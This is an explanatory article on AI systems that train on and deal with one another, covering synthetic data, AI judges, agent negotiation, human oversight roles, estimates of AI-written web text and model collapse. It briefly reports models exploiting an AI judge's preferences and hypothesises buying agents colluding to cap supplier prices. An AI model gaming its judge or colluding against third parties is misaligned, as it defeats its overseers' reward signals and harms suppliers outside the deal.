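# AI systems that train and deal with one another, and the place of people among them

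## In what ways do AI systems depend on one another, and where do people come in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on models, programs that learn their behaviour by training on large amounts of data. For most of the field's history, that data mainly recorded what people had written, drawn, said or done, and a person read what the finished model produced. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and companies run AI systems that exchange messages, work and money with other AI systems, so a person no longer always reads a model's output.

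AI systems depend on one another through two links. In the data link, one model's output becomes training material for another. In the interaction link, systems already in use deal with each other directly. The data link can have longer-lasting effects, because misleading training data can bias every purchase the resulting model makes, while a misleading message from another system can spoil one purchase.

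This invented example shows both links. A firm wants to offer a shopping assistant for kettles. It has 2,000 customer reviews, too few for training, so it has a large model (the writer) produce 100,000 more. Another model (the filter) discards the poor ones. A third model (the shopping model) trains on the remaining reviews and the 2,000 from customers. The firm then builds a buying agent on the shopping model, and a shopper tells the agent to find a kettle for less than $40. The buying agent haggles with a kettle seller's agent and pays $36.

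### The data link

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and ways of reasoning. In post-training, developers adjust the model for particular uses, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding the better answers it produces. Improvements in AI capabilities come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international expert report.

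Human data means text, ratings, demonstrations or records that people made and developers use in training. Synthetic data comes from a model or a simulation, often starting from a small amount of human data. Self-Instruct, an early method for producing synthetic data, used a model to expand 175 instructions written by people into 52,000 training examples. In the kettle example, the 2,000 customer reviews are the human data. The writer can vary what those customers reported and draw on whatever its own training data contained about kettles, but it has never used one. If a lid tends to jam after a year and nobody has written about it, the 100,000 new reviews will mention the problem only by luck.

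Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Here the writer is the teacher and the shopping model is the student. Distillation is common among models that anyone can download. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares several families of these models. Google's Gemma 3 models learned from a larger teacher in both pretraining and post-training, though Google has not identified that teacher. The smaller Qwen 3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from larger Qwen 3 models in post-training. Microsoft's Phi-4 models rely heavily on synthetic data.

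A teacher also makes mistakes, and its student can inherit or amplify them. If developers repeat this training over several generations, the models may lose accuracy and variety, an effect known as model collapse. Developers therefore often place a verifier between teacher and student, a separate check that accepts or rejects what the teacher produces. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) names three forms a verifier can take: comparison with a known correct answer, a test that a computer can run, and the judgement of a more capable model.

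The first two forms work well for computer code and mathematics, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but they work poorly for kettle reviews. Software can check the phrase "holds 1.7 litres" against the manufacturer's specifications, but a person has to pick up the kettle to find out whether the handle stays cool.

For text of this kind, developers often use an AI judge, a model that scores outputs or chooses between them, frequently in place of a human rater. The filter in the example is an AI judge. A judge may work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and developers can use its scores directly as the reward in post-training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reviews research on this approach and reports that models trained against one judge increasingly exploit that judge's particular preferences, producing answers that it rates highly but that a separate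 panel of judges does not prefer. Using a judge only to select data can also skew the data. If the filter favored long, cheerful reviews, the reviews it kept would tend to be long and cheerful even if the kettles were bad.

The same model can be the writer, the filter and the student. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models generated candidate answers, checked them and then trained on the ones that passed. People still designed the procedure, but it could run without anyone reading individual answers.

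### The interaction link

A model that only produces text could not make the purchase in the example. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their behavior. An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a harness, the code around the model that calls it repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps track of the task. The buying agent's harness would pass the shopper's request to the shopping model, run the product search specified in the model's output, return the results, and continue this way until the purchase is complete.

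The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. The shopper is the buying agent's principal, and the kettle seller is the selling agent's.

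Agents can exchange work as well as goods. In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental labour market for agents, each agent receives tasks from its principal and may list them for other agents to bid on. The winning bidder does the work, and the agent that posted the task reviews the result and decides how much of the bid to pay, which must be at least half. Periodically, the market shuts down its poorest agent and copies its richest.

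Agents from different companies need shared rules of communication, or protocols, to deal with one another. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects them to each other. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, reported in *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) that rival AI companies are working together on more protocols. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds existing protocols for reaching a resource, paying for it, and establishing who an agent is and how it has behaved, but none for deciding who gets a resource when many agents want it. If ten thousand agents try to buy the last 500 kettles, a seller or platform has to choose a rule, and that choice determines which shoppers go without.

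Either link can form an automated pipeline, a chain in which one AI system's output becomes another's input without a person handling each item. The links can also join up. Suppose the buying agent posts a review after delivery and the firm collects it for the next round of training. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write this circuit as

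Dₜ → AIₜ → Aₜ → Dₜ₊₁

where Dₜ is the data available at time t, AIₜ is the system's processing of it, Aₜ is the action that follows and Dₜ₊₁ is the data that the action leaves behind. They offer the formula as a concept and do not estimate anything with it. It does make one practical point clear, which is that a firm that inspects only its starting data will miss what its own agents add later.

### Where people can act, and whom the results reach

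At every step of the kettle example, someone can act and someone may bear the consequences of what the systems do.

| Step | Where a person could act | Whom the result affects |
|---|---|---|
| Customers review their kettles | Customers choose what to report and, where the terms allow, whether to permit reuse | Customers whose words the firm reuses |
| The writer produces 100,000 reviews | Staff choose the model, the instructions and the quantity | Manufacturers whose kettles the writer describes wrongly |
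| The filter discards some reviews | Staff write the rubric and rate a sample by hand | Shoppers whose concerns the rubric omits |
| The shopping model trains | Staff set the mix of human and synthetic data, test the model, and release it or hold it back | Everyone who later relies on the model |
| The two agents negotiate | The shopper and the seller set price limits, and either can insist on approving the deal | The shopper, the seller, and rival sellers whom the buying agent passes over |
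| Payment and delivery | The shopper can cancel or return the kettle, and the payment company can block the transfer | The shopper and the rest of the household |
| A new review enters the data | The shopper can write it in person, and the firm can record its provenance (where it came from and what produced it) | Users of the next version |

These entries can be grouped into five roles. A *source* is a person whose text, ratings, demonstrations or other records end up in training data, like the customers who wrote the first reviews. A *judge* scores outputs or chooses between them, like the employee who rates a sample by hand. The shopper and the seller are *principals*. An *overseer* has the authority to stop, change or correct what a system does, like the manager who can hold back the shopping model. An *affected third party* experiences the result of an exchange without taking part in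 it.

Third parties are the easiest to overlook, because no one in the exchange has to consult them. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. The buyers would all get what they asked for, at the suppliers' expense.

One person often holds several roles. Many agents ask their users to approve actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The two roles can conflict. A shopper who wants a kettle by Friday has a reason to tap "approve" without reading the request, even though an overseer is supposed to read it.

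In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a real market in which no person approved the deals as they were made. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods. The employees were principals before trading began and judges afterwards, when they rated the deals in a survey. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned, a mistake that asking them to confirm the deal would probably have caught. Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

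### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish three kinds of human oversight. In *in-the-loop* oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In *on-the-loop* oversight, a person watches the system at work and intervenes when something looks wrong. In *over-the-loop* oversight, a person sets the goals and reviews the overall results. They recommend combining the three according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that is above a certain value or concerns vulnerable people.

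In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens when that person does nothing. If the buying agent cannot pay until the shopper confirms, the shopper is a "gate" and is in the loop, however routine the confirmation has become. If the agent pays unless the shopper objects within ten minutes, the shopper is a "switch" and is on the loop. Baum and Laux have no separate category for a person over the loop, and count both limits set in advance and periodic reviews as on-the-loop control.

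They also use the word "oversight" more narrowly than most. In their view, the human oversight that a law may require is a kind of on-the-loop control, and it exists only where the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. There is a case for this narrower usage, since people formally assigned to review a system often fail to catch its errors. But it would exclude the shopper's confirmation, which most people would call oversight, so the broader sense is more convenient for describing people's roles.

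The number of reviews limits where the firm can place a person. An employee who read one synthetic review a minute would need about 1,667 hours, or some 42 working weeks, to read all 100,000, and the writer could produce another batch in the meantime. In practice, the firm will read a sample and rely on the filter for the rest. IMDA similarly concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and that organisations should therefore reserve human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

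### Why the question became practical

None of this mattered much when models produced little text that anyone trained on and stopped after each answer to wait for a person. Models now produce more text than any group of human writers could, and agents can work for hours between human instructions. De Domenico (2026), in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, describes a move from stand-alone models to systems of agents that divide labour and coordinate over time, and argues that understanding their interactions will matter as much as improving individual agents.

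Even without that understanding, businesses already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), though they are still working out how much authority to give them. Investors are also funding infrastructure for agents. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) describes new companies that are rebuilding online services for agents, because existing search engines, browsers and phone lines were designed for people who read at human speed.

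## How much of what AI systems learn from was made by other AI systems?

Some AI-made text gets into training data by accident, because developers collect pages from the public web, where people now publish a lot of AI writing. Developers make the rest on purpose, as the firm did in the kettle example. Estimates of AI writing on the web range from 10% of English-language pages to about half of new articles, depending on what the researchers counted. There are fewer figures for text made on purpose, but several developers report making trillions of words of it.

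### AI-written pages on the web

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, scans the public web about once a month and publishes the results, and many developers take their web text from this archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US research organisation Pew Research Center, used 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 scans between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. The researchers ran every page through Open Pangram, a detector that is itself a model and has learned the patterns of wording and sentence structure that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. It gives each page a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The researchers counted pages that scored 0.2 or more, which made up 10% of the July 2026 sample.

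The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hardly anyone was publishing AI text then, so most of those flags must be mistakes, and the detector cannot reliably measure shares of AI text below about 1%. This makes little difference for .com sites, where the detector flagged about 9% of pages in the 2026 samples. But it flagged only 0.8% of .gov pages, or about five out of 669, and all five could be errors.

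Many web pages are older than ChatGPT, and no chatbot could have written them. The detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random selection.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers at Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive also arrived at about 35%, but theirs is the share of newly published websites that AI had written or helped to write by mid-2025. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled web addresses that the Internet Archive had saved for the first time in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph at each address and reported the results as shares of newly published websites.

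The marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and lists. Its 2025 study of 65,000 web addresses found roughly equal numbers of AI-written and human-written articles, as Axios reported in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. Graphite's 2026 update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used three detectors instead of one and estimated that AI wrote 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years, and close to 50% since then.

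These figures differ mostly because some studies count only new pages and others count old ones too. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 pages on the web are newer than ChatGPT, and that AI wrote a third of those. A study of new pages would report 33%, and a study of all pages would report 10%. The share is higher still among articles, because companies use AI to produce them cheaply in the hope of attracting search traffic. Graphite's count also leaves out pages that are not articles, such as shop listings and forum threads.

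A newer study is harder to reconcile with the rest. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English-only pages the estimate was 33%, three times the Pew result, even though both studies used the same archive and detector.

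| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages from the same scan dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in all languages, August 2026, corrected for detector errors | 24% |

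One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. In its simplest form, such a correction starts from the fact that a detector flags some AI pages and, wrongly, some human ones:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the share of pages flagged, p is the true share of AI pages, s is the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, and f is the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. For the Pew study, q is 10% and f is about 1%. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector caught 72% of fully AI-written passages in one English test set. With that value for s, p is about 13%, still far below 33%. For p to reach 33%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages at Pew's setting.

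The two studies also prepared their pages differently. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removed login screens and menus. They seem to have run the detector at a more sensitive setting, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in the Pew samples. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, the true share for English pages could plausibly be between a tenth and a third.

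The studies also appear to disagree about the trend. Graphite finds a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before 2025 to 8.1 since. Both could be right. If AI keeps writing half of all new articles, its share of all pages will keep rising as new pages appear and old ones disappear. Growth could also have shifted to kinds of pages that Graphite does not count.

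### What the detectors miss

Detectors do well on text that a chatbot writes in response to a simple request. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in 2026 on 297 passages of this kind, and none missed more than two. When Epoch AI instead showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for new text in the same style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Two of the detectors made no mistakes on 495 passages written by people, while the third wrongly flagged 4% of them.

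Open Pangram is less reliable in other languages. In a test set of non-English texts, it caught only 36% of the AI-written ones, according to Visokay and colleagues. It also flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, possibly because it reacted to site templates instead of the writing. Their 17% estimate for non-English pages therefore depends heavily on the correction, and they had no test texts for many of the languages.

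Researchers can correct for a detector's known error rates across millions of pages, but not for a single document. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Many texts are also neither clearly human nor clearly AI-written, because a person may outline a piece, ask a model for a draft and then rewrite half of it.

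### How AI writing has changed the web

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text. For each of 33 months, they measured the share of AI text in their sample and another property, such as the rate of false statements, then checked whether the two rose together.

They found evidence for two of the six. As AI text became more common, pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful in tone. AI-written sites were also 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. This direct comparison is useful because a correlation over 33 months could reflect other changes on the web.

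The first study found no significant evidence that AI text brought more factual errors, fewer links to outside sources, wordier writing or a more uniform style. With so few monthly samples, it could have missed small effects. The result on style also depends on the measure, which compared the three-character sequences in different texts. Bestvater and colleagues looked for specific habits and found that, among pages newer than ChatGPT, em dashes had become about twice as common since 2023 and the "it's not X, it's Y" construction nearly three times as common. The public is more convinced than the evidence warrants. In a survey for the first study, 83% of US adults leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are disappearing.

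### From web page to training data

Developers choose which web text to keep for training, so the share of AI text in a model's training data can differ from the share on the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. On the best-connected sites, such as Harvard and the Financial Times, 12% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, mostly small businesses and personal sites. So a developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less AI text. Developers can also use scans of the web from before ChatGPT, but a model trained only on those would have no information about later events.

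Another option is to screen a whole collection before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection with older human text on three measures: how varied its vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences appear, and how much three small models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so such a screen can mistake them for AI text. With a simple cut-off, SynthSentry flagged clean text four times as often as intended, though a more careful cut-off brought the rate close to the target. The tests were small and do not show whether screening improves the resulting model.

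### How developers make training data

When developers train on synthetic text deliberately, they know which text is synthetic because they made it. They usually start from material that people wrote, have a model generate new text from it, score and check the results, remove duplicates and then train on what remains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes most of these steps for a model that the chip company NVIDIA released for anyone to download.

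The starting material is called the seed. NVIDIA used articles from FineWiki, a cleaned-up copy of Wikipedia, as seeds for a set of factual questions, and court opinions, contracts and regulations as seeds for legal training data. The Korean company SKT used real questions from users and keywords from science textbooks, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Most of the knowledge at this stage therefore comes from people, many of whom, such as Wikipedia's volunteers, probably do not know they are supplying it.

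A model then generates the new text, following prompts written by staff. For the factual questions, NVIDIA extracted informative statements from each article and gave them, with their context, to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which wrote a question about each statement. Other developers rephrase whole documents. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI selected good web pages and had models rewrite them as questions and answers, in a more instructive tone, or in a denser form.

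Models also score the material. NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model to judge whether answers to questions about US federal regulations were correct. SKT's process, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), uses models to filter documents by quality. It also rates each document's difficulty so that training can move from easier to harder material. People set the standard for quality, and the models apply it to each document.

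Developers disagree most about verification. NVIDIA checked the format and structure of its general question sets and applied further filters for each task. A format check will catch a multiple-choice question with a missing option, but not one with a false answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers left most of their synthetic pretraining data unverified. They did not compare mathematical solutions with known answers or run the code that their models wrote. They argue that strict filtering would make the data less varied, and that synthetic data on this scale easily becomes repetitive. Their approach assumes that variety matters more than correctness in pretraining. This assumption would be harder to defend in post-training, where the model would imitate the wrong answers.

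Removing duplicates takes little human effort beyond deciding how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. The K2-Horizon team also checks for repetition by compressing its data, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text.

Finally, staff decide how much synthetic data to include and test whether it helps. When NVIDIA added its legal datasets to a smaller model's training data, the model's average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Several of those datasets closely resemble the tasks in LegalBench, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of question rather than a better grasp of law.

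### AI ratings in place of human ones

Models have also taken over much of the rating that people used to do in post-training. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the main model.

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced some of the human comparisons. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model judged which of two answers followed them better. The model judged harmlessness, while people still rated helpfulness. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that more than 98% of the data it used in post-training its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic. People had annotated only about 20,000 examples.

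NVIDIA's newer models rely on AI feedback. The reward model released with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has Qwen3 in its name, which suggests that NVIDIA built it on one of Alibaba's models. NVIDIA still calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, although a model gives the scores during training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company also trained more than ten specialist teacher models, which gave the main model feedback on each token (a word or part of a word) of its answers. No human rater could give feedback in that much detail. People still influence the result through the principles they write and the examples they rate, but each of their decisions, including any mistake, now affects far more training data.

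### What developers disclose

Reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of the amounts. K2-Horizon's training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For Trinity Large, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion, and the developers trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the generated text went into that mix, it made up about 40%. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for a collection of 19.7 trillion, or about 23% if each token counts once. The synthetic share rose to 64% in the later phases of training. The developers wanted a model strong in Korean, but they had far less good text in Korean than in English.

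However, developers choose whether to train on a high share of synthetic data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose main pretraining stage used 5.9 trillion tokens of what its developers call natural data, such as web pages, academic papers and code. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

Some developers reuse synthetic data that others made, which makes the total harder to trace. About 70% of the training data in *Motif 3* (2026) comes from collections that NVIDIA has published. NVIDIA's own mixes combine ordinary web text with synthetic versions of it, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) shows, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much of Motif 3's data a model wrote. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that its developers call "sovereign" but trained partly on a dataset that NVIDIA had generated with models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

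Even a precise percentage would need careful reading. A rephrased web page counts as synthetic although a person supplied its facts, so the synthetic share can make the human contribution look smaller than it is. Data counted as natural can make it look larger, because any web pages collected since 2022 may include AI writing. Repetition also matters, since developers often train on some datasets several times. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists every source dataset, its size and how often the developers repeated it, and notes that most developers give only a total.

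Some developers disclose less than that. Alibaba has not said how much text it used to pretrain Qwen3.8, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), which tries to estimate from the finished model how often certain pieces of text appeared in its training data. Because the mix of languages and subjects is also secret, the study uses six assumed mixes. Even a good estimate would not show whether a person or a model wrote the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the data mix behind their leading models either. Nobody outside those companies can say what share of it came from other models unless the companies choose to disclose it or a law requires them to.

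## Does training on AI output make models worse?

It can. Models degrade if each new one learns only from the output of the one before, a process called model collapse. Developers can prevent most of this damage by keeping their human data and checking the synthetic data they add to it. Rare facts and minority ways of writing are the hardest to protect, because they can fade while a model's average scores hold steady or improve.

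### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one of the kettle firm's 2,000 customer reviews mentions a lid that jams after a year. Suppose also that the writer reproduces every complaint at exactly the rate in its training data, which is better than any real model manages. If the firm has it write 2,000 new reviews, the chance that none of them mentions the lid is

(1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the firm then trains its next model only on the new reviews, that model may have no evidence that lids jam, and later models in the chain can't recover the lost complaint. If the complaint survives, it could still be lost in the next round. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing it rises to about 84%, while a complaint that began in 200 reviews would almost certainly remain.

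These losses are never reversed, so they add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in their 2024 *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They show that a chain of perfect copyists must end with a single kind of output, and that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data. They call the first stage, when rare cases disappear, early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

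Real models add two further kinds of error. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best version of the model. Either error can put things into the next training set that were never in the original data, so later models can become wrong as well as narrow.

### The same process with a bell curve

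A model of how long kettles take to boil could consist of just two numbers, the mean and the variance of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). In each generation, someone draws n boiling times from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those n values most probable. The fitted variance is

v = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

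where x̄ is the average of the sample. A sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so this estimate comes out slightly too small on average:

E[vₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) × E[vₜ], and therefore E[vₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × v₀

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up this average, so most runs end with less, and half end with less than about 13%.

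Correcting the bias does not solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues use the unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1 instead of n and keeps the expected variance constant, and prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random rises and falls multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value, so a typical run declines even though the average over all runs does not. The mean also drifts, and nothing pulls it back towards the true value.

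Sample size makes a large difference. With a million values per generation, 99.99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, shows that simplified models of this kind collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in the training set. If the sample started at 100 values and doubled each generation, about 98% of the expected variance would remain indefinitely.

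Training sets for language models contain trillions of tokens, so sampling error alone would barely affect their common patterns. It would still affect any fact that appears in only a few documents, however large the whole collection is.

### The original experiment with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on Wikipedia articles reduced the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

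The team then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset, and repeated the cycle. When later generations trained on none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

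The samples of text show the damage more clearly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original fine-tuned model continued with muddled but relevant text about architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. The team suspected that repetition was causing the collapse, so they penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled.

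This experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it is weak evidence of how fast collapse would happen in a commercial one. OPT-125m is tiny, and the team fine-tuned it instead of training it from scratch. They also generated text with beam search, a method that looks for highly probable continuations. Beam search removes unusual wording directly instead of leaving it to be lost by chance, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

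### Replacing old data or adding to it

Few developers would throw away their human data each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, where each model generation's output replaces the previous data, with accumulation, where that output is added to all the data collected so far.

They worked out both cases for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each model labels n examples for its successor, and the labels include some random noise. If E₁ is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error after t generations is

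replacement: E₁ × t

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E₁

When each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the full amount of new noise. When the data accumulates instead, the batch from generation t makes up only 1/t of the total, so its noise shifts the model by 1/t as much. Because the error is squared, each batch adds to it in proportion to 1/t², and the sum of these additions is finite.

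Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain its success. To test this, a third policy replaces the old data with a larger synthetic dataset at each generation, so that each model trains on as many examples as it would under accumulation. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁.

| Policy | After 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old data with the same amount of new | 2 | 10 | 100 |
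| Replace old data with ever more new data | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

The team found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data in this test came from models. The error on unseen stories rose with each generation under replacement, and rose faster when the team made the models favour likelier words, but it stayed level or fell under accumulation. A model that generates the shapes of molecules also held steady over eight generations of accumulation.

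Models that generated images of faces, however, got slowly worse even when the team kept all the data. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Keeping old data therefore limited the average error but did not fully protect the less common details.

A learner that keeps its old data does not necessarily benefit from adding new synthetic data. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied how well a learner can estimate an average when it cannot tell human examples from synthetic ones. If all data after the first round are synthetic, the error settles at π²/6 times its starting value, as in regression. A learner that ignored everything after the first round would do better, because its error would not grow.

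When each new batch of training data includes some human data, how fast the model improves depends on the batch's synthetic share. Up to one half, the error falls about as fast as with human data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, it falls more slowly. At three quarters, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. For a simple classification task, Amin and colleagues prove that ordinary training can stop improving once the share passes one half. Other algorithms can still learn the task at any share, although the proof does not account for how much computation they would need.

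### When keeping the old data is not enough

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, and for large training sets they find that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the answers, d is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared gap between synthetic answers and true ones. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so past a certain point, collecting more data in the same proportions does not help.

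This is a weaker kind of collapse than the word suggests. With a synthetic share of 1%, the floor is p²c² = 0.0001c², which a developer would notice only after reducing all other errors to about that level. The trade-off matters sooner with larger shares. Adding as many synthetic examples as human ones halves the first term but adds a quarter of c². If the error from human data alone were 0.01, adding the synthetic examples would reduce the total error only if c² were below 0.02.

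Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse when a model's error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues call it collapse when the error stops falling, so both results can be true of the same model. Dohmatob and colleagues also assume that the teacher, the source of the synthetic data, always has the same flaws. Amin and colleagues instead assume that the latest model generates each round's synthetic data, so the data improve as the model does.

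Dohmatob and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models on simple stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the gains from further training, though the test did not run long enough to reach the predicted plateau. In a separate test with only synthetic data, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens but worse beyond about 30 billion, so using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem.

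Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study whether accumulating data prevents collapse under maximum likelihood in general, with each generation adding n examples to all the earlier data. If the family of models is smooth, so that small changes to a model's parameters make only small changes to its output, every model stays close to the truth with high probability, even as the human share of the data approaches zero. For this to hold, n needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations.

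Without smoothness, even the second generation can fail. In one example, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is almost perfect, but it puts a tiny probability on values between 2 and 3. Its synthetic data have roughly a one-in-five chance of including such a value. If they do, the best fit in this artificial family of models is a tall, narrow spike around that value, so the second model puts substantial probability where there should be none.

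Barzilai and Shamir think that a failure of this kind probably requires such abrupt behaviour, and that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. If they are right, a developer who keeps the human data is unlikely to see sudden collapse. But their theorem is about how close the model is to the truth overall, and a model that is close overall can still miss a fact that appears once in a million documents.

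### How verification changes the result

All these results assume that developers add synthetic data without checking it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for instance, shows that a simple statistical language model always collapses when it is trained only on synthetic data. A verifier changes this by adding information that the model does not have.

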